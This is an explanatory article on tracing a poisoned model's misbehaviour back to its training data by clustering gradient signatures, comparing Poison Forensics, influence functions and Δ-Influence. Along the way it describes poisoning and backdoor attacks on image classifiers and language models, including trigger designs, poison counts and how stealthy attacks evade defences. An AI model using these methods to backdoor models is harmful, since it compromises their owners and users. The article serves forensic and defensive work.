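# Clustering training samples by their influence on model parameters to trace a behaviour to its data

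## The tracing problem and the ideas it needs

Training-data traceback means finding the training samples that caused a behaviour already seen in a trained model. It began in machine learning security as a response to data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training samples so that the trained model misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses. One way to trace the behaviour is to group the samples by how they change the model's parameters, remove a group's effect from the model, and check whether the bad behaviour remains.

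The standard example uses road signs. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took a traffic-sign detector and a dataset of 8,612 American sign images. They added copies of stop-sign pictures with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The network they trained on this mixture had an average accuracy of 89.3% on clean signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It also classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

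Now suppose a company owns such a classifier, doesn't know about the sticker trick, and finds this photograph in its logs. It has the model, the full training set and this one image, and it needs to find which training pictures caused the mistake.

### What a tracer starts with

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, posed this question for neural networks and gave the first solution. They start from an event $(x_a, y_a)$, which consists of the exact input and the unwanted output that the model gave for it. Besides the event, the tracer needs the model's architecture and parameters, the training procedure, and all of the training data. The last requirement can be hard to meet, since a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model may never have held the original data. The tracer does not need to know the kind of attack or how much poison there is. They assume that the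 attacker may control up to half of the training set but cannot change the training procedure or the finished parameters.

A poison sample is one that somebody inserted or altered to give the model the unwanted behaviour; every other sample is benign. The responsible set is the samples that the tracer identifies as the cause. Its precision is the share of those samples that are poison, and its recall is the share of all poison samples that it contains. If a dataset holds 1,000 poison samples and the tracer identifies 900 samples, of which 810 are poison, precision is 90% and recall is 81%. Low recall can let an accomplice escape, but low precision can be worse. A company that knows where each sample came from will follow the responsible set to a data vendor or a breached server, and a benign sample in the set may lead it to an innocent party.

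The responsible set covers only this event. If a second attacker had taught the same model to misread signs with a picture of a bomb on them, a tracer who starts from the Post-it photograph should exclude that attacker's samples. Not every event is caused by poisoned data. The model may be poor, or the input may be an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input at the time of use without touching the training data.

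Unwanted behaviour can also come from data that nobody tampered with. Language models lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on ordinary instruction data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss as a tracing problem too.

### Gradients, influence and the other tools

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the network does on a sample $z$. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a particular label. A label given a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05, and one given 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$ lists the slope of the loss along every parameter. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction,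 so a sample's gradient shows how training on that sample would change the parameters.

Tracers rely more on gradients than on how examples look, because the examples that weaken a language model's safety often contain nothing harmful, so a text filter flags little. Reddy and colleagues argue that the gradient describes what training on an example would do to the model, and that two examples that look nothing alike can push it the same way.

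The plainest definition of a sample's effect is counterfactual. Train the model again without the sample, and measure how its behaviour changes; the difference is the leave-one-out effect. For a dataset of 50,000 images that would mean 50,000 fresh trainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a cheaper estimate from robust statistics:

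$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,g(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training sample, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the input on which the model's behaviour needs explaining, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on either one, taken at the trained parameters. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $g(z)$ represents the training sample's push on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters. This change is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat and smaller where it curves steeply, because moving far in a steep direction would sharply raise the average training loss. The leftmost gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the loss on the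 test input.

$\mathcal{I}$ is the rate at which the test loss changes as $z$ gains weight in training. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ samples changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. In a traceback, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the event with the wrong output as its label. Removing a useful poison sample should raise the test loss, because the model becomes less sure of the wrong answer. Some researchers, including Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, drop the minus sign from the definition of $\mathcal{I}$, which gives such a sample a positive score.

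The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, with a single minimum, and that training has reached that minimum. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and argued that they stay informative when the assumptions fail. Recent evidence from language models is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which data the models had learned it from. The samples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

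The same counterfactual applies to any subset $T$ of the training data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) uses the term "leave-$T$-out effect" for what would have changed if all of $T$ had been missing. Tracing a behaviour to clusters of samples requires estimates of this group effect.

The tracer can form the subsets with k-means clustering. The user picks a number $k$, and the algorithm places $k$ centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ clusters whether or not the data has $k$ natural groups, so the split alone is not evidence that such groups exist.

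The remaining tool is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain samples had never been in its training set, without retraining it from scratch. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for text summarisers by gradient ascent, taking small steps that raise the loss on the detected poison samples and so reverse their earlier effect on the parameters. This takes 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor for about 1,000 poison samples. If the quality of summaries on clean text falls below 95% of its original level, the procedure goes back to an earlier copy of the model.

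### Kinds of poisoning

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the inputs and their labels. The stop signs with yellow squares are an example. The square is a trigger, so the model gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs that carry it and behaves normally on the rest. A standard accuracy test therefore shows nothing wrong. Security researchers call the result a backdoor. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks at the training pictures can see that their labels are false.

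A clean-label attack changes only the inputs and leaves the labels correct. The United States standards agency, NIST (2025), gives malware detection as a realistic setting, since attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform while antivirus tools assign the labels. Such an attack can still plant a trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) altered images so that they remained plausible but became hard to classify, and the network relied on the trigger because it was easier to learn.

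Triggerless poisoning is a clean-label attack aimed at one particular input, which the attacker never modifies. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built it out of a collision between features. Take a target image $t$ and a correctly labelled base image $b$ from another class, and search for the poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

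where $f$ gives the network's internal features just before its output layer. The first term drags the poison towards the target in feature space, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps it looking like the base image to a human. When the network learns to put the poison in the base class, the target beside it tends to follow. With only the last layer in training, a single poison image flipped its target in every one of 1,099 trials on pictures of dogs and fish. With all layers in training the attack took 50 poison images and worked up to 60% of the time. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, later made triggerless attacks work on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by matching gradients instead of features.

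This kind of attack is hard to trace because the poisoned samples have no sticker to search for and no false label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, adds that these samples lie on or near the region of legitimate data, so simple filters miss them.

The amount of poisoned data may also be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of poisoned documents that an attack needed stayed nearly constant across that range, so the poisoned share of the data shrank as the training set grew.

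### Looking for poison before any attack

Two methods from 2018 already used many of these techniques for prevention. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the observation that a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons. They trained a network on the suspect data, ran every training sample through it and recorded the activations, which are the numerical outputs of the last hidden layer. For each class, they then reduced the activations to fewer dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means.

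Chen and colleagues offered several rules for deciding which cluster, if either, was poison. The quickest is to compare their sizes, since an unpoisoned class tends to split roughly in half, whereas a poisoned one yields a small cluster and a large one. Another is to measure how cleanly the two clusters separate. The slowest is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and check how it classifies the removed samples. If it assigns most of them to a class other than their label, the cluster counts as poison.

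Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for outliers. For each class they took the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of every sample, subtracted the class average $\hat{R}$, and found the direction $v$ along which the samples vary most (the top singular vector, in the language of linear algebra). Each sample's outlier score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

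The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the network. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 per class, 250 poison images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90% of images that carried the trigger. After retraining, this rate usually fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

The method is guaranteed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance within each population. The guarantee is weaker for rare poison, which requires a larger distance. The defender must also supply an upper limit on the amount of poison, which determines how many samples to delete.

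Researchers still use spectral signatures, for instance on models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but stealthier attacks defeat them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on a class of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The defence knew in advance which class held the poison and could flag 135 images, yet it caught no poisoned images for most of the image pairs in the trial. NIST also notes that spectral signatures and activation clustering fail against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

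### What the event adds

Both methods run before anyone has seen the model misbehave, so they have to infer which samples are poisoned from patterns in the data. Shan and colleagues wait until an attack has succeeded and somebody has noticed. That is too late to protect the people in the car, but it gives the tracer a specific error to test against. The tracer can remove the effect of any group of training images from the model, then run the model on the Post-it photograph again. If its confidence in "speed limit" collapses, the group contained something that the behaviour needed. If the confidence holds or rises, the group was not responsible for this error. The test doesn't require a theory of what poison looks like or a limit on how much there is.

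Chen and colleagues had come close with their retraining rule, but they had no event to test against. They could only check the removed samples against the samples' own labels, and a correctly labelled image with a trigger on it may well pass that check.

Forensics supplements prevention but does not replace it. It deals with one observed event at a time, after the damage, and can take hours because no real-time decision depends on the result. It can catch attacks that prevention misses, such as when an attacker breaks into the server after the defence has screened the data and before training begins. NIST describes it as a further layer of defence. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) extends the approach to models that many participants train jointly, where the tracer looks for malicious participants instead of samples.

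The search that Shan and colleagues built around the event runs as a loop:

1. Compute a signature for every training sample, a gradient that shows how the sample moves the parameters, which they measure against a null label that gives every class equal probability.
2. Cluster the signatures of all samples still under suspicion into two groups.
3. Remove each cluster's effect from a copy of the original model by functional unlearning, a fine-tuning that makes the model behave as if it had not learned from that cluster, and replay the event.
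4. Discard a cluster as innocent if its removal does not weaken the behaviour.
5. Return to step 2 with the samples that remain, and name them as the responsible set once they can no longer be split or pruned.

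## Why search for groups of samples

The loop tests whole clusters of training samples. It would be simpler to score each sample for its effect on the event and identify those with the highest scores, but this can fail when many samples cause the behaviour together, because the behaviour may not depend on any particular one of them.

### An effect that no single sample shows

Suppose that a training set of 50,000 images contains 100 poison samples that teach a classifier to label a stop sign with a Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, and that any 30 of them are enough to teach this. If we remove one and retrain, the other 99 still produce the behaviour, so the removed sample's leave-one-out effect is zero. The same is true of every other poison sample and of a typical benign sample, so we can't use these scores to distinguish the two. Adding up the scores of all 100 poison samples also gives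 zero, even though retraining without all 100 ends the behaviour. This is a group effect, meaning an effect that the samples have together but that doesn't appear when any one of them is removed alone.

How much a sample matters depends on which others are still in the training data. The behaviour survives the removal of 70 samples and ends when the 71st is removed. The 71st would look decisive if tested at that point, though it is no different from the first 70.

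Removing random subsets works little better than removing single samples. If the tracer removes a random half of the training set, about 50 of the 100 poison samples remain, which is more than enough to cause the behaviour. The behaviour would end only after the tracer had removed roughly 70% of all the data, and the tracer would learn almost nothing about the cause from such a large removal. Trying every subset is infeasible because the number of subsets doubles with each additional sample. The tracer needs subsets in which the poison is far more concentrated than in the full dataset, and clustering is a way to get them.

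Shan and colleagues observed that the poisoning attacks of the time all relied on a critical mass of samples, each of which contributed little. They concluded that a tracer should look for sets of samples, and designed their method around this.

### How much poison makes a critical mass

The best measurements come from language models. Souly and colleagues tried to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase by mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size they tested, but failed with 100.

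Their models with 500 poisoned documents closely resemble the worked example. The documents all followed one random recipe, so they were more or less interchangeable. Removing any 250 of them leaves a 250-document attack, which still works, but removing 400 leaves only 100, which is too few.

The critical mass is therefore a number of documents rather than a share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest. A tracer cannot assume that poison makes up any particular percentage of the data, and a random sample will contain hardly any poison.

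The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poison samples, raising clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the attack's success. The number of poison samples needed varies with the attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poison samples mattered more than their share of the data, but its backdoor in a tool-using agent never took hold with fewer than 750.

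Souly and colleagues' finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poison samples has two limits. When they packed many poison samples into the same training batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. They also tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more data.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a case in which an attack's success depended heavily on the share of poisoned data. The poison samples were answers to prompts that began with the user name Michael, and the attack succeeded when the trained model answered such prompts in German. With the training set fixed at 30,000 samples, the rate of German answers rose to 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, but fell to zero when all of it was. Without clean data, even twenty times as many poison samples produced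 at most 4.0% German answers. Clean samples can thus help the poison work, so removing a benign cluster might weaken the behaviour and make the cluster appear responsible for it.

### What summed scores get wrong

Unlike the zeros in the example, real influence scores in a smooth model are usually small but not exactly zero. The influence formula is also linear, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores, which may differ from the actual effect.

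Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how accurately influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training points. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier that is quick to retrain, on five datasets that included hospital records, spam e-mails and handwritten digits. They built 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Most of the groups were meant to be hard cases. Some contained points with similar feature values or similar gradients, and others contained points that all strongly influenced the same test input. The researchers then removed each group, retrained the classifier and compared the actual change with the prediction.

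The predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, but their order was mostly right. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). The predictions also tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal lowers the loss on the test input. Removing a poison group raises the loss on the event, so summed scores are likely to understate the effects of the groups that the tracer is looking for.

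The bias comes mostly from the curvature of the loss. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of sample $i$, and let $H$ now be the matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss. For a removed set $T$, the influence estimate of the change in parameters and a more accurate one, the one-step Newton approximation, differ only in that matrix:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{influence}} = H^{-1}\sum_{i \in T} g_i \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{Newton}} = H_{-T}^{-1}\sum_{i \in T} g_i$$

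$H_{-T}$ is the same matrix computed without the removed samples. The influence estimate assumes that removing the group leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged. But those samples supplied some of the curvature, so without them the loss surface is flatter in the directions where they contributed, and the parameters move further than estimated. On most of their datasets, Koh and colleagues found that the Newton estimate was very close to the result of actual retraining.

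They also worked out the case of $m$ identical copies of one training point, which is nearly the worked example again. For a linear classifier with two classes, the Newton estimate of the change in the model's raw output on the test input is

$$\frac{m\,s}{1 - m\,h}$$

where $s$ is the influence score of one copy and $h$ is the share of the curvature in that point's direction that one copy supplies. Suppose that 100 copies supply 99% of the curvature between them, so $h = 0.0099$.

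| Copies removed | Sum of single scores | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1s$ | $1.01s$ |
| 50 | $50s$ | $99s$ |
| 70 | $70s$ | $228s$ |
| 90 | $90s$ | $826s$ |
| 100 | $100s$ | $10{,}000s$ |

The two figures agree almost perfectly for one copy, but for all 100 the sum is too small by a factor of 100. Removing the last ten copies produces more than nine tenths of the effect. Koh and colleagues note that the correction is large when few of the remaining points lie in the direction of the removed ones. A trigger fits that description well because benign pictures don't contain it.

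Nothing guarantees that the ranking will hold either. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. The high correlations on real data surprised them, and their theory did not explain them. They left open whether the same would be true of neural networks.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, later explained why the Newton step is so much more accurate. They analysed logistic regression with $n$ training samples, $d$ parameters and $k$ randomly removed samples, where $n$ is much larger than both $k^2$ and $d^2$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step grows as $kd/n^2$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the gap between the two estimates is greater than that error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, so nearly all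 of the influence function's error comes from the curvature it leaves out. But the Newton step takes more computation, because it needs a new inverse matrix for each group the tracer considers, while an influence function can reuse one inverse for every group.

A method that takes less compute corrects each sample's score for the curvature lost when only that sample is removed, then adds up the corrected scores. *Rescaled Influence Functions* proposed this and found it accurate on real image, text and audio data, for groups of up to 5% of the training set. It does little for redundant samples. In the table above, it would multiply each score by 1.01, giving a total of $101s$, while the Newton estimate is $10{,}000s$. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that different samples overlap little, but copies of one trigger overlap a lot.

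Picking samples greedily from a ranking can also miss the most influential group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to five points. Removing point A has the largest effect of any single removal, so a search that builds its set one sample at a time starts with A. The best three points to remove are the three at the left. Each has less effect than A individually, but removing all three makes the line flat. The search cannot put A back, so it never finds this group. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that recomputing the scores after each removal does not fix the problem when the top single sample is outside the best group.

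Shan and colleagues tested single-sample scoring on a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, which they had inserted by poisoning a tenth of the training data. Influence functions identified the poisoned samples with less than 69% precision and recall, while their own clustering method reached 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall. On ImageNet, the influence computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, while the clustering method took less than two and a half hours on one.

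They attribute the poor accuracy to the group effect, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out another cause. They note that earlier work had already found that influence functions perform poorly on deep networks, so a better estimator might do well on the same task without using groups.

### Scoring samples one at a time after all

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for this alternative in *Δ-Influence*. Like Shan and colleagues, they start from a single event and assume no knowledge of the attack. They compute influence scores with EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse of $H$ with little enough computation to be practical for neural networks. They then look at how each sample's score changes when the event changes, rather than ranking samples by their raw scores.

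To find poison samples, Li and colleagues alter the test image, for example by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and pair it with a random label. They then recompute every training sample's score, and repeat this with several different alterations. A poison sample supports the wrong label for the original image, so its score drops each time. Benign samples' scores don't change in a consistent direction. The method flags a sample if its score drops past a threshold under nearly all of the alterations. They then retrain the model without the flagged samples and check whether the attack still works.

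They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, using a standard image network and three attacks. Two were dirty-label attacks, the BadNets patch and the frequency trigger, which is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The third was Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack by gradient matching. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images on CIFAR-10 and 125 on CIFAR-100, where BadNets needed 350. The comparison included raw EK-FAC scores and TRAK, which approximates a deep network by a related logistic regression to reduce the computation needed to estimate influence. It also included activation clustering and spectral signatures, which do not use the event. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

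| Method | CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.3 / 88.3 | 1.4 / 96.8 | 3.6 / 88.3 | 0.5 / 78.4 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 1.3 / 82.6 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2 / 99.1 | 2.1 / 93.4 | 2.2 / 94.9 | 0.6 / 100 | 0.3 / 55.2 | 1.6 / 96.3 |
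| TRAK | 1.4 / 70.6 | 1.0 / 49.8 | 1.9 / 93.6 | 0.5 / 96.8 | 0.2 / 48.0 | 1.4 / 100 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9 / 100 | 0.8 / 17.4 | 2.8 / 67.1 | 0.9 / 96.8 | 0.4 / 47.2 | 3.2 / 70.0 |
| Δ-Influence | 13.3 / 100 | 3.3 / 19.4 | 17.6 / 99.1 | 2.9 / 100 | 2.1 / 62.4 | 37.3 / 96.9 |

Li and colleagues counted an attack as removed if, after retraining, it succeeded on fewer than 5% of the affected test images. By that standard, Δ-Influence removed the attack in all six settings. Activation clustering and raw EK-FAC scores each removed it in three, and no other method did better. Δ-Influence also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images only slightly.

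Single-sample scoring works as a repair tool, but it is much weaker at identifying the poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10 with the frequency trigger, the method flagged all 500 poison images along with more than 3,000 benign ones, a precision of 13.3%. On CIFAR-100 with the same trigger, it flagged about 33 benign images for every poison image. The other methods were worse, and several did hardly better than choosing images at random, which would give a precision of 1% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on validation data, which a tracer with no known poison could not do, although they report that a threshold of zero generally works as a starting point.

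Both changes to the event contribute to the result. When Li and colleagues changed only the label, the method still caught every frequency-trigger image on CIFAR-10, but precision fell from 13.3% to 6.3%. When they changed only the picture, precision rose to 28.9% and recall dropped to 26.4%. Using more events also helps. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, using five misread BadNets images instead of one raised precision from 49.0% to 66.7%. Using raw EK-FAC scores also removed all three attacks on Imagenette but reduced accuracy more, so Δ-Influence had a smaller advantage there.

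The results for Witches' Brew bear most directly on the group effect. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poison, yet retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 80.6% that the method had missed and kept the poison it had found, the attack still succeeded every time. The poison samples were clearly not interchangeable, since the attack depended on about 97 images and did not need the other roughly 400. The two tests are not exact opposites, because the first also removed more than 2,800 benign images, which may have contributed to the attack's failure.

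Other attacks behaved more like the worked example. The frequency-trigger attack kept working unless nearly all of its poisoned samples were removed. For BadNets, Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the attack still worked after a random half of the poisoned samples were removed. In their own tests, however, a tracer did not have to find every poisoned sample to stop the attack.

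When the search started from a known poison sample in the training set instead of the event, recall for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.4% and the attack remained fully effective. The proposed explanation is that one poison sample is only weakly linked to another, while all of them together act on the event.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) adds to the evidence from Δ-Influence for single-sample scores. It traced the poor results of earlier estimators to a weakness in all gradient-based influence scores, and corrected it by rescaling. The rescaled scores were good at identifying influential groups of training samples in speech, image and text data, even when the attacker tried to evade the method.

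### When single scores are enough

These results conflict less than they appear to, because scores can greatly underestimate a group's effect and still be higher for poison samples than for most benign ones. Koh and colleagues found much the same in linear models, where the sizes were wrong but the ranking was good, and single-sample scoring relies only on the ranking.

The method is enough when the aim is to repair the model and the owner can spare a few thousand benign samples, which are removed along with the poison. It also suits attacks like Witches' Brew, in which a minority of the poison samples causes most of the effect and those samples stand out. It is fairly quick, too, as detection on Imagenette took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

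The case for searching for groups is strongest when someone will be held responsible for what the search finds. A list on which 33 out of every 34 samples are benign is useless for deciding which data vendor to confront. Nobody has compared the two approaches under equal conditions, and the published figures favour Shan and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 while Li and colleagues poisoned 1%, because high precision is easier to reach when there is more poison to find. If Δ-Influence had flagged the same number of benign images in its BadNets test but had ten times as much poison to find, its precision would have been about 68% instead of 17.6%, still well below 99.5%.

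Groups are also necessary when redundancy lowers the samples' individual scores so much that they can't be distinguished from those of benign samples. Even a good ranking doesn't show whether the top samples caused the event. Li and colleagues answered that question by removing all the samples they had flagged and retraining, which tests the samples as a group.

Testing groups helps only if the clustering puts enough of the poisoned samples in the same group. If it splits the 100 interchangeable samples into two clusters of 50, removing either one leaves enough poison to sustain the behaviour, so neither cluster appears to cause it. Whether the poisoned samples stay together depends first on the signature that the tracer computes for each sample.

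## Computing a signature for each sample

The clustering step compares signatures by distance, so samples that had the same effect on the model should have similar signatures. The most faithful signature would be the change in the parameters after retraining without the sample. Shan and colleagues used a gradient instead, because retraining for each sample takes too much computation and each training run adds its own randomness.

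A sample's gradient depends on which label the loss uses, which layers the gradient covers and when in training the tracer computes it. The tracer can then correct the gradient for curvature, rescale it and compress it, but each of these choices discards some information.

### The target label

Shan and colleagues used a null label, which assigns equal probability to every class, instead of the sample's own training label. The two labels produce clearly different gradients in the classification layer, the last layer of the network.

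Let $h$ be the column of $m$ activations that enter this layer, and let $W$ be its matrix of weights, with one row for each of the $K$ classes. Leaving out constant offsets, the layer computes a raw score for each class, $a = Wh$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

For a target $q$ whose probabilities add up to 1, the cross-entropy loss is

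$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k a_k + \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

Its slope with respect to the score $a_k$ is $p_k - q_k$. The weight $W_{kj}$ affects only the score $a_k$, and it does so by multiplying $h_j$, so its slope is $(p_k - q_k)\,h_j$. Written for the whole matrix,

$$\nabla_W L = (p - q)\,h^{\top}$$

The gradient has one row per class. Each row is the activations multiplied by the difference between the model's probability for that class and the target.

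Suppose a three-class network gives a training sample the probabilities $p = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$, and the sample's label is the first class.

| Target | $q$ | $p - q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(-0.10, 0.05, 0.05)$ |
| Null label | $(0.333, 0.333, 0.333)$ | $(0.567, -0.283, -0.283)$ |

Training moves against the gradient, so a step on the training label raises the score of the first class and a step on the null label lowers it. The null-label vector is also more than five times as long as the training-label vector. Only the training-label gradient fades as the network fits the sample. If training continues until $p = (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005)$, the training-label vector shrinks to $(-0.001, 0.0005, 0.0005)$, while the null-label vector grows slightly, to $(0.666, -0.333, -0.333)$.

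Networks often fit poisoned samples very well. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. The networks classified every new zero as an airplane, whereas networks trained without the 150 zeros did so about half the time. Yet influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential samples. The zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs, and their gradients had shrunk too.

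Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoid the shrinkage while keeping the training label. They take the gradient of the log-odds of the correct class, $f = \log\frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$, instead of the gradient of the loss. Since $L = \log(1 + e^{-f})$, the two gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla f$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ approaches zero as the network fits the sample. Dividing the example above by this factor leaves $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$, which stays the same size however confident the network becomes. Park and colleagues multiply the factor back in when they score samples, but someone who only wants to cluster the samples could leave it out.

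Functional unlearning, a later step in the traceback loop, fine-tunes the model towards the same null label, so a sample's signature, with its sign reversed, is the first step of unlearning that sample. Shan and colleagues expected unlearning poison samples to move the model towards parameters at which the attack fails, and unlearning benign samples to move it back towards its random starting state.

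The drawback is that the null-label signature is computed without the sample's own label. Two identical pictures of a stop sign, one labelled "stop" and the other "speed limit", therefore have the same signature. In practice the labels still affect $p$, because a network that has fitted its training data usually predicts the label it was given for each sample. But if the network has failed to fit a mislabelled sample, the signature contains no sign of the false label.

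### The layers

Shan and colleagues compute the gradient for the classification layer only. The null target $q$ is the same for every sample, and $h$ fully determines $p$ once training has fixed the weights. Their signature is therefore a function of $h$ alone, though they do not state this explicitly. It re-weights the activations but adds no information to them.

The re-weighting does change distances. For two samples with signatures $s$ and $s'$, the dot product is

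$$s \cdot s' = \big[(p - q)\cdot(p' - q)\big]\,(h \cdot h')$$

When the network is almost certain about both samples, the bracket is close to $1 - 1/K$ if the network puts them in the same class and to $-1/K$ if it puts them in different classes ($2/3$ and $-1/3$ with three classes). Samples in different predicted classes therefore end up far apart. Within one predicted class, every squared distance is the squared distance between the activations multiplied by $1 - 1/K$, so k-means would split the class as it would split the activations. The result is close to the activation clustering that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. Where the network is confident, any advantage over their method within a class must come from the event and the replay test.

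A result from Shan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They tested TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes and which is designed to make poison and benign samples overlap in the network's activations. The samples still separated in signature space, and Shan and colleagues suggested that a measure of each sample's effect on the parameters describes poison better than activations do. A function of $h$ cannot separate samples with identical $h$, but it can enlarge small differences, for instance when the network is less confident about the poison. Samples that overlap in one layer may also be distinct in the next. Either explanation would fit the result even if the signature contained no new information.

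For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, poison samples had an average normalised distance of 0.19 from the centre of all poison samples and 0.65 from the centre of all benign samples. For a face-recognition backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses, the distances were 0.39 and 0.62. These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because the benign centre is an average over every class, and a benign sample of the target class would probably lie far from it too.

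#### How much of the layer is necessary

The classification layer of an ImageNet model is large. If 1,536 activations feed 1,000 classes, it has about 1.5 million weights. Shan and colleagues therefore kept a random selection of the weights and ignored the rest. They tested the effect of this on ImageNet with a BadNets backdoor:

| Share of the layer's weights kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
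| 0.1% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

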